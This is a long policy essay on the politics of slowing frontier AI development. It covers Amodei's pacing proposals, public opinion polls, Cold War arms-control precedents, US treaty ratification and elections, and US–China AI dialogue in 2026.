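Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. But he also argues that democracies can slow down only by as much time as they are ahead of China. If that lead is shorter than a year or two, getting the extra time depends on the third step, the least developed part of the plan.

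The replies supported the direction but left the terms open. Elon Musk, who had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed about pacing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the details still needed work. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the opposite advice, "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Anton Leicht points out that the industry had not agreed on what to measure. A slower pace could mean limits on what models can do, on computing power, or on the share of computing power used to develop new systems.

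On 23 September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. Trump and Xi met in Washington the next day and soon agreed on their dialogue about AI. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) suggests that the executives' public remarks helped create favourable conditions. That is plausible, but the two governments had been discussing AI since at least May.

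In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the first essay into five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI), and pacing. He still called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He also noted that a White House document, the Accord on Super Intelligence, had recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This is the best sign that his proposals reached policymakers, though the one that reached them requires nothing from China.

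### The charge that companies want rules that suit them

David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for their own benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation but does not want Amodei to design it, because Anthropic is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

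The suspicion is reasonable. A company in the lead benefits if everyone has to slow down together, and large companies can afford audits more easily than small ones. Amodei himself says a benefit of coordinated pacing is that frontier developers need not lose their commercial advantage, nor the United States its lead. Huang also has an interest, since Nvidia sells the chips.

A rule that benefits its backers can still be a good one. DuPont backed international limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the substitutes, and the limits still protected the ozone layer. Terms designed to preserve an American lead are a more serious problem for an international agreement, because they give Beijing a reason to refuse, as the Baruch Plan gave Moscow one. Amodei wants China to coordinate on safety while the United States continues to restrict its access to advanced chips. Shultz (2026), in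 *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an "AI Cold War". The accusation seems too strong, since he also supports talks, but Chinese officials could easily read his essays the same way.

The charge also weakens the companies' influence on voters. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a September survey, found that 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Coxon may have reached so many people partly because he had given up his job.

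### What the polls measure

Americans are worried about AI and want it to develop more slowly. The American results below come from the Quinnipiac poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and a Politico poll quoted in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026). The others come from YouGov's polling for the campaign group ControlAI, from the University of Melbourne and KPMG, and from the polling company Ipsos.

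| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing in the US? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Should AI companies have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | US adults | What should US companies do about the pace? | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
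| Politico, September 2026 | Americans | Is there a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity? | 63% yes |
| YouGov, January 2025 | More than 2,000 British adults | Should the law ban AI smarter than humans? | 60% in favour |
| Melbourne and KPMG, winter 2024–25 | About 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China | What regulation of AI do you expect? | 76% international laws |
| Ipsos, spring 2024 | Online panels in 32 countries | Do AI products have more benefits than drawbacks? | 83% yes in China, 39% in the US |

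Other polls found broadly similar views. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Just before the November midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

Support for a treaty is harder to judge. Expecting international laws is much vaguer than accepting inspectors or a cap on computing power, and most of the American questions concern only American companies. Respondents in the Politico poll split over whether slowing down was acceptable if their country might fall behind. But *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that when AP-NORC asked about priorities one at a time, about eight in ten adults rated human control of AI as extremely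 or very important, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. So the fear of falling behind seems to matter most when a question presents a trade-off between safety and keeping up. A verified agreement would be meant to remove that trade-off, but none of the American questions in the table offered the option of both countries slowing down together.

The public's worries also differ from those of the people calling for limits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Many voters worry most about their jobs. Governments can respond to job losses with taxes and retraining, and to misuse with policing, so neither worry leads directly to a limit on frontier AI.

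The effect of public opinion also depends on how much priority voters give AI. People say AI matters when pollsters ask about it directly. But Gallup regularly asks Americans an open question about the country's most important problem, and as late as 2025 hardly anyone named AI. Attention has grown since then, and data centres became an issue in major races in 2026. Even so, a politician can lose votes by taking the popular side if opponents are more likely to switch votes over the issue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 75 percent of voters favour a treaty and 15 percent oppose it. If one in 50 supporters would switch votes over the issue, backing the treaty gains a politician 1.5 percent of the electorate. If one in five opponents would switch, because their jobs or savings depend on AI, the politician loses 3 percent.

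At present the public seems more likely to permit an agreement than to force one. Mild support would still help a president who has already decided to make a deal, because the deal would be easier to get through the Senate if few voters objected. A leader in either party could take up the issue, since neither has much of a reputation on AI to protect so far. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults said they trusted neither party to handle AI well.

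### The nuclear freeze

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s is the best American test of whether the public can force an agreement. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In June 1982 up to a million people marched to Central Park in New York. The idea was also simple enough to put on a ballot, and that November voters approved freeze proposals in eight of the nine states that held votes.

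Polls showed that about 70 percent or more of Americans supported a nuclear freeze, but support fell sharply when pollsters added that the Soviet Union might cheat or end up ahead. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, and the Senate rejected one in October. In 1984 Walter Mondale ran for president in favour of the freeze and lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan, who opposed it. The two superpowers never adopted the freeze.

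Historians and political scientists disagree about whether the campaign achieved anything else. Lawrence Wittner, in *Toward Nuclear Abolition* (2003), argues that the American and European peace movements pushed Reagan towards arms control. He cites Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the White House saw the freeze as a threat to its weapons budget and to Reagan's re-election. Jeffrey Knopf, in *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998), makes the narrower claim that public pressure helped bring the administration into talks on long-range missiles in 1982. Beth Fischer, in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997), gives more weight to Reagan's own fear of nuclear war. David Meyer's *A Winter of Discontent* (1990) describes how politicians adopted the movement's language while diluting its demands.

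Knopf's claim is the easiest to accept, because the talks opened when the movement was near its peak. The INF Treaty came long after the protests had faded, but Reagan had proposed its zero option only weeks after huge protests in Western Europe against the new American missiles. Those protests probably helped produce a proposal that a different Soviet leader could later accept.

The movement could also put pressure on only one side. Soviet authorities harassed the few independent peace activists in Moscow, and American marchers had no way to influence the Politburo. Campaigners for an AI treaty have the same problem with Beijing.

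### Whether leaders would act to save themselves

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argues that the world can get limits on AI without a disaster. He says concern has grown for more than fifteen years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. In his view, job losses could create the political will for limits even if no AI system ever escaped control. He thinks most people are inattentive or misinformed rather than indifferent, and that deliberate efforts such as the employees' letter can change that.

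Krueger's newest argument is that historical comparisons with other hazards are misleading. Politicians could wait for an oil spill or a reactor accident before acting because their own lives were not at risk. A single AI catastrophe could kill everyone, including them, and it might come without a smaller disaster first. Leaders who understood this would treat AI as they treat a possible war with a rival power. His best comparison is the atomic bomb, whose power governments recognised before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted nuclear disarmament.

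This is a good reason not to assume that accidents like Chernobyl set the pattern for AI. But the nuclear comparison supports his argument less than he suggests. Governments that believed an atomic bomb was possible before seeing one tried to build it, and disarmament talks failed. Leaders often prepare for a possible war by arming, and, as in the earlier game, fear alone does not make them trust the other side to stop.

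Leaders' concern for their own survival may not be a very strong motive to seek an agreement. ABC News reported that a senior safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans over the next decade at 10 percent. Trump is 80, and an American man of that age already has more than a 50 percent chance of dying within ten years. Leaders who care about their grandchildren, their country or their place in history have more reason to act.

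A common objection to Krueger is that people form beliefs like these emotionally, learning much more from events they can feel than from history or abstract forecasts. Altman's account fits this, since he had signed the 2023 statement on extinction but spoke of a visceral reaction only after an actual break-in. The break-in hurt nobody, so the experience does not have to be a disaster. Fiction may also be enough. One critic of Krueger's argument recommends detailed fictional scenarios, and the film *The Day After* disturbed Reagan. The events of 2026 support Krueger's claim that informed people can change their minds without mass deaths, but give less support to the idea that presidents will do so by reasoning about extinction.

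### What is known about Chinese elite opinion

Some of China's best-known AI scientists have publicly taken extreme risks from AI seriously. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the technology company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed the 2023 extinction statement. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, met Hinton, Bengio and others in Beijing. They agreed on "red lines" for AI, including that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval. Seventeen Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that December.

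In September 2026, China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Ten days later in Washington, Xi said that China and the United States had the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The two positions are compatible if Beijing wants safe AI but suspects that an American proposal to slow down is meant to hold China back. Scott Singer, writing with Leicht, thinks the ministry's reaction probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position, and that it could change as Chinese companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Berkowitz, however, saw no one in China having second thoughts like those of American executives.

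Outsiders know very little about what Chinese leaders say in private. The scientists who attend international meetings are those most willing to talk to foreigners, and they may not share the views of the scientists who advise the Politburo. Executives have good reason not to contradict a national strategy. Even Xi's phrase "human control" is ambiguous, because it could mean preventing AI from escaping its developers or making sure it obeys the Communist Party.

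Chinese public opinion does not resolve the uncertainty. The Ipsos panel was more urban, educated and affluent than China as a whole, and people may answer cautiously when the state promotes a technology. The optimism may still be genuine, since many Chinese people have seen new technology arrive as their incomes rose. In either case, the public cannot vote Xi out for ignoring its views. Evidence that Beijing would accept a competitive disadvantage for the sake of safety would be more informative than any poll or speech. For example, it could delay a leading Chinese model because of a loss-of-control risk, even though American competitors were about to release theirs.

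## Elections and changes of leader

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three weeks later his government refused to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration. This change followed directly from an election, and no disaster or swing in public opinion explains it.

A new leader may have different beliefs about the danger or the rival and depend on different supporters. New leaders also haven't spent years defending the old policy, so they can drop it with less embarrassment. The usual example is Gorbachev, who accepted missile terms that earlier Soviet leaders had refused. These differences can work against an agreement as easily as for one. Turnover also makes agreement harder for governments that want one, because foreign governments that have watched one president undo another's promises will wonder how long the next promise will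 last.

### How much new leaders change

*Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change* (Leeds and Mattes, 2022) argues that new leaders may change foreign policy when they represent different social groups from their predecessors. Leeds and Mattes expect less change in democracies, where the way leaders are chosen and the rules for making policy limit both the incentive and the opportunity to change course. *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (Mattes, 2023) applies this argument to the succession from Obama to Trump to Biden.

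Much of the evidence comes from votes in the UN General Assembly. *Leadership Turnover and Foreign Policy Change* (Mattes, Leeds and Carroll, 2015) used these votes to measure changes of policy. According to Old Dominion University, Matthew DiLorenzo and Bryan Rooney found that turnover affects the votes across a wide range of international conditions. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that outside pressures such as rivalry do not stop a new leader from changing course.

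UN votes are easy to count, but they may be a poor guide to agreements that affect a government's security, because casting a vote has few consequences for the government. A country can also be consistent on average and still reverse itself on one subject. Biden's AI policy was unusually easy to reverse because it consisted mostly of an executive order, a small testing institute and non-binding declarations, all of which a new president could undo without a vote in Congress.

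If Leeds and Mattes are right, a new ruling coalition in China could change its policy more than an election changes American policy, but Xi Jinping has led the Communist Party since 2012.

### Why hawks pay less for a treaty

Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, ask how much more a dove would have to concede than a hawk to get the same deal. This question is more useful than the saying, common since the lifelong anti-communist Richard Nixon visited China in 1972, that only a hawk can make peace with an enemy.

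In one formal model, the president knows whether the rival will keep its side of an arms treaty, but the senator whose vote decides ratification does not. Dovish presidents value military strength less relative to domestic spending, and the most dovish would cut weapons even if the rival cheated. The senator therefore learns little about whether a treaty is safe from the fact that a dove proposed it.

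Suppose, with invented numbers, that the senator starts out 50 percent confident in the rival and needs to be 75 percent confident to vote yes. Any president would propose the treaty if the rival were trustworthy. If it were not, a dove would still propose the treaty 80 percent of the time and a hawk 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the senator's confidence after a proposal is

- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 56 percent if the president is a dove
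- 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 91 percent if the president is a hawk.

A dovish president can overcome this disadvantage by winning the endorsement of a hawkish senator who specialises in defence and also knows the facts. In return, the president offers a concession, usually more military spending in areas the treaty does not cover. Other senators may know about the bargain and still believe the endorsement, because a sufficiently hawkish specialist would not support a dangerous treaty in exchange for that concession. Kreps and colleagues call the concession the "ratification premium".

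They then compare two pairs of agreements on American and Soviet (later Russian) long-range nuclear weapons.

| President | Agreement | Inauguration to signature | Price at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, Republican | SALT I, 1972 | 3 years 4 months | Low | Senate approved the main treaty 88–2 |
| Carter, Democrat | SALT II, 1979 | 2 years 5 months | Higher defence spending, under negotiation | No Senate vote |
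| George W. Bush, Republican | SORT, 2002 | 1 year 4 months | Low | Senate approved it 95–0 |
| Obama, Democrat | New START, 2010 | 1 year 3 months | A major modernisation of the nuclear arsenal | Senate approved it 71–26 |

Carter came close to a bargain with the Senate. Then a series of crises, including the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, made senators distrust Moscow and demand too many concessions for a deal to be reached.

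The comparison supports the theory, but four cases are too few to show whether the president or the treaty's terms made approval easier. SORT was easy to approve partly because it required so little. It added no inspections and expired on the day its limits took effect. Kreps and colleagues also leave out the concessions presidents make to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, such as those Kennedy made to secure the test ban.

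For AI, the theory suggests that Trump, if he wanted a deal with China, could get it through the Senate with fewer concessions to hawks than a Democrat would need. Republican senators would find it hard to call him naive, since he has spent two years promising to win the AI race. A Democrat elected on a promise to slow AI down would have to offer hawks something in return for their support, perhaps money for military AI or tighter controls on chip exports. The military money would weaken the agreement's effect, and the export controls might drive Beijing away.

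The model also leaves out voters. That was reasonable for New START, because 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty just before the Senate voted, but it would be less reasonable for an AI treaty after 2026.

### Joining and leaving

A president who wants to ratify a treaty needs the Senate to hold a vote and two-thirds of it to vote in favor. The Senate has had the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea since 1994 and has not voted on it. It rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 13 October 1999, after years of negotiation. Bower (2008) describes the rejection as a major setback for the effort to stop nuclear proliferation. Other governments had already made concessions in the negotiations and could not get them back after the vote.

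Executive agreements avoid the two-thirds vote, but presidents have less freedom to make them alone in arms control than in most areas. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armed forces or armaments in a militarily significant way. Nixon sought an act of Congress for the part of SALT I that froze the number of missile launchers, and both houses approved it by simple majority. A cap on commercial AI training might fall outside the law, but opponents would argue that the law applies because the Pentagon uses commercial models.

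A successor can leave either kind of agreement. Obama joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016 without asking the Senate. Trump announced in 2017 that he would withdraw, but countries could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect for them, and then had to wait another year to leave. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the presidential election, and Biden rejoined within weeks of taking office. Trump took the country out again in January 2026.

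Senate approval would not have prevented this. George W. Bush left the main SALT I treaty, which limited missile defences, in 2002 with six months' notice and without asking the Senate. The Constitution does not mention withdrawal from treaties, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether a president can withdraw alone. In 2023 Congress passed a law forbidding a president to leave NATO without its approval. Congress could protect an AI treaty in the same way, although no court has tested whether such a law is constitutional.

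China would have to allow for the risk of an American exit. In the earlier game, a government that saw a 10 percent chance of disaster needed to be 77 percent confident that its rival would hold back. Suppose China trusted the sitting president completely but thought there was a 30 percent chance that the next one would leave the agreement early. Its confidence would be 70 percent, which is not enough. A long notice period would help by giving China time to catch up before the United States could exploit its withdrawal.

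### From Biden to Trump, and Trump in 2026

Biden's order had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. His administration also held official talks on AI with China in Geneva in May 2024. Trump ended the reporting duty and renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The American refusal to sign the Paris statement fits this change in policy, but Britain also refused, saying the text did too little on global governance and national security. So a government that took safety seriously could also have had reasons not to sign.

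In 2026, American policy moved partway back without an election. *从自由放任到提前审查* (Gao 2026), a Chinese account of the change, describes three factions in the administration. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter limits because adversaries might turn frontier models into weapons. David Sacks wanted companies to race ahead. Chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured letting companies volunteer their models for early review.

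On 21 May Trump was due to sign an order that included a 90-day government review of AI models before their release. He cancelled the ceremony that morning, reportedly after speaking to Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. On 2 June he signed a nearly identical text that asked companies to allow up to 30 days for the review, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. The signed order ruled out any compulsory licence.

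The export-control order against Anthropic's newest models came ten days later, and Anthropic settled the dispute by routing risky requests to an older, weaker model. At the end of the month, OpenAI limited its new models to partners whom officials approved one by one. Gao quotes Trump as saying on 2 July that AI needed some guardrails but as little interference as possible.

Trump sounded much more hostile when the chief executives called for a slowdown in September. He called the alarm a hoax and said, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*).

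Trump wrote on social media that all the country needed was a smart president, according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he accepted that some regulation was necessary but gave no specifics.

Two weeks later the White House announced its accord with the companies, and the vice president stressed that the administration preferred working with them to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). In October Trump created a four-member Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force reports directly to him and Wiles (Gulf News, 2026, *Trump unveils 'Super Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI*). By December it had told frontier developers to hire outside safety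 auditors by the end of the month, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes the administration's approach as, in effect, approving advanced models before release.

Trump has greatly changed his position on whether the government should examine AI models, but hardly at all on whether it should slow their development. He cites China's progress as his reason for refusing to slow development, though he has not said that he would want a verified agreement that slowed China too.

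### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. An early count gave them 220 seats in the House and 53 in the Senate, including two independents, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026). On that count, a treaty would need 14 Republican votes even if every Democrat supported it.

Data centres were the main AI issue in the campaign. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped Democrats in key races. But people can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without wanting a treaty on frontier AI.

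The AI industry's election spending achieved little. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they act independently of candidates, put $79 million of AI money into 68 congressional races. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz back the largest network, Leading the Future, which wants light regulation. Anthropic backs its rival, Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's allies spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nine defeats in the first twelve competitive races called, though its figures combine the two industries.

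The safest conclusion from these defeats is that politicians now have less reason to fear the industry's money. The defeats do not show that voters punished opponents of regulation. Most Republicans supported by either AI network lost, but Republicans lost nearly everywhere that year. In the Democratic primary for a New York House seat, Public First spent about $15 million on Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and he lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

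A Democratic Congress would not necessarily be dovish on China. In early December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive over the diversion of its chips to China.

### Would a domestic law help?

By mid-September 2026, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI legislation (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

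Three stronger bills had been proposed by 4 December. Hashim and colleagues explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. An earlier version, which she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws.

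The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican sponsor, matters most for an international agreement. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". If it passed, a president who agreed on such bounds with China could apply them to American companies without another law from Congress.

The Minamata Convention, which restricts mercury, is a good precedent. The United States joined it in 2013 by executive agreement, because existing American law already let the government carry it out. Companies subject to limits at home would also have a reason to want the same limits abroad, as DuPont did with CFCs.

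The benefit is smaller if the agreement has to go through the Senate. A UN convention on the rights of disabled people drew heavily on American law, yet in 2012 the Senate voted 61 to 38 in favor, five votes short of the two-thirds needed. Many opponents objected to the international commitment even though the United States already had similar rules. A domestic law could also reduce the pressure for a treaty, as reforms did after Three Mile Island, or commit the United States to restraint that its negotiators could have offered in exchange for Chinese restraint.

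Most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, its main requirements would start to apply in December 2028, a month before a new president could decide how strictly to enforce them.

### The dates ahead

Anton Leicht expects the first opening soon after the new Congress meets in January 2027. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, written in early 2026, he argues that Democrats had little reason to compromise before the midterms because they could campaign on the issue and get a better law later. After the midterms, he expects few members of either party to want to have done nothing. He thinks Trump would probably sign a law that Congress passed, since a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of succeeding him.

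Leicht was right that Congress would pass no major AI law before the midterms and that Bores would probably lose. He expects the opportunity to pass such a law to close from about late 2027, as presidential candidates start using AI to distinguish themselves from rivals in their own party. His forecast concerns American legislation, so it implies at most that the US government could prepare in 2027 for an international agreement.

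The Chinese Communist Party will hold its next congress, where it renews its leadership every five years, in the autumn of 2027. Xi will be 74 and has no obvious successor, so he may well stay. In that case the congress would not bring the kind of turnover that Leeds and Mattes study, although it could change who advises him. Officials have reason to avoid controversial concessions while they compete for promotion, so Xi might find it easier to compromise after the congress. If so, China would become more receptive to an agreement just as the primaries made the United States less receptive.

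Americans will elect a president on 7 November 2028. Hashim and colleagues expect AI to be a major issue, and a poll for their publication, Transformer, found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. Candidates could respond by promising to negotiate with China or to beat it safely. Representative Nathaniel Moran, who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, advises his fellow Republicans to offer safeguards that still let America move fast.

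The new president will take office on 20 January 2029 with four years to negotiate and will not be bound by Trump's public commitment to winning the AI race. Obama signed New START sooner after his inauguration than the other three presidents in the table signed their agreements, and he could build on decades of earlier nuclear treaties. New START entered into force two years after he took office. At the same pace, an AI treaty negotiated by the next president would take effect in early 2031.

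## Whether an AI agreement needs better relations between the United States and China

The next American president may want an AI agreement but inherit a bad relationship with China. Some people think that would rule an agreement out, because they believe AI matters too much to each country's power for the two governments to settle it separately from trade, chips and Taiwan. Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* notes that Beijing sees AI as a crucial driver of "comprehensive national power". After visiting Beijing in May 2026, Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails "when we are competing with each other", according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

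Others think that rivals make agreements because they distrust each other. Allies such as the United States and Britain have never needed a treaty to limit each other's missiles. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to prevent accidental nuclear escalation because both thought a launch by mistake would be devastating. On this view, Washington and Beijing could agree on AI even during a trade war if the agreement were narrow enough.

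### Linkage and the agreements of 1972

The Nixon administration tried to make progress on arms control depend on Soviet cooperation on other issues, a policy it called "linkage". The Johnson administration had been about to announce talks on long-range nuclear weapons in August 1968, when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Richard Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger then delayed the talks for some months in 1969, hoping for Soviet help over Vietnam and the Middle East. They got little help, and the talks opened that November anyway.

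In May 1972 it was the Soviet leaders' turn to decide whether to link the issues. Two weeks before he was due in Moscow, Nixon mined the North Vietnamese harbour of Haiphong, which Soviet supply ships used, and stepped up the bombing. The Soviet leaders still received him. On 25 May the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and the next day Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT I.

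SALT I limited missile defences and froze the number of missile launchers for five years. Each side used its own satellites to check the other's compliance and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. The Incidents at Sea Agreement was much less demanding. It required warships to keep clear of each other and not to aim their guns at the other side's ships in mock attacks, but it did not limit how many ships either navy had or where they could sail.

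The 1972 summit seems to have been a success for linkage, since Brezhnev wanted Western trade and Nixon's visit to China that February had alarmed him, so he had a lot to lose by cancelling. It also seems to support the case for narrow deals between rivals, because Brezhnev set aside an ally's war to get an arms agreement. The two leaders did not need to settle their other quarrels, but each had to want something from the other.

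Détente, a general easing of tension, mostly developed alongside these agreements. Some of it came earlier, as when the four powers occupying Berlin reached an agreement on the city in 1971. A trade agreement followed in October 1972. But the Vietnam War was still going on when the leaders signed SALT I, and the United States put its nuclear forces on alert in October 1973 during a war in the Middle East.

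After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, hostility between the superpowers stopped new limits on weapons but not the routine work of avoiding accidents. President Carter asked the Senate to put SALT II aside, talks on a complete test ban lapsed in 1980, and the two countries signed no new treaty limiting nuclear weapons until 1987. But officers from their navies kept holding annual reviews of incidents at sea, and in 1984 the governments agreed to add fax machines to the hotline. They also largely observed SALT II's limits until 1986 without ratifying it.

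China may be quicker than the Soviet Union was to cut off even that routine work. According to *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*, China ended climate talks in 2022 because Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. It also cancelled meetings on safety at sea, the two countries' closest equivalent to the US–Soviet naval reviews. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. China could therefore stop using an AI incident channel during a crisis over Taiwan, when an accident would be most dangerous.

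The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against smallpox through much of the Cold War. The Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed a worldwide eradication campaign in 1958, and his country donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, Donald Henderson, led the World Health Organization's intensified effort from 1966, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. But neither superpower had to give up anything it valued, so the campaign is a better precedent for joint safety research than for limits on AI. Cooperation also did not stop the Soviet Union from secretly developing smallpox as a weapon, even after it joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, which has no inspectors.

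### Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen

Relations between the United States and China improved before the two governments agreed on anything about AI in 2026. In the spring of 2025, each raised tariffs on the other's goods above 100 percent. They agreed on a truce that autumn, and Trump and Xi then met three times in 2026.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Trade and chips at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a government dialogue | A new Board of Trade to discuss tariff cuts. China was holding up purchases of Nvidia's H200 chip, which Washington had approved |
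| Washington, September | The dialogue set up, with an incident channel | Tariff cuts planned on $30 billion of goods from each side, and an extension of the truce |
| Shenzhen, November | Talk of "guardrails" and of human control over military AI | New American limits on China's access to advanced chips three days earlier |

None of these results binds either government. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes the dialogue as covering model testing and serious incidents, with no commitment to slow AI development. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

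The American and Chinese accounts differ after each meeting. In May China's foreign ministry announced the dialogue when the White House had not yet formally done so. In September the White House said that both countries had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, is nearly identical to the White House's text but uses "AI" throughout.

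The differences between accounts of the Shenzhen meeting matter more. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement to set up guardrails but gives no details. The Chinese account, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi's statement that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention the agreement on military decisions that Bessent reported. It does include Xi's warning about Taiwan and Trump's statement that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence.

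China had already accepted a narrower version of the military point in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States tightened its chip controls again about two weeks later. Tsinghua CISS (2026), a research centre in Beijing, cites that statement and the 2024 Geneva talks as progress the two countries made even as their competition over technology intensified.

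These episodes support narrow agreements up to a point. Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington restricted chips, much as Brezhnev received Nixon after the United States mined Haiphong harbour. But every official result on AI so far has come from a meeting between the leaders or from talks they had agreed to hold. The two governments held no official dialogue on AI for two years after the Geneva talks, according to Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Xiao Qian, of the same Beijing centre, thinks progress needs "a minimum level of mutual confidence" and advises against new sanctions just before a dialogue.

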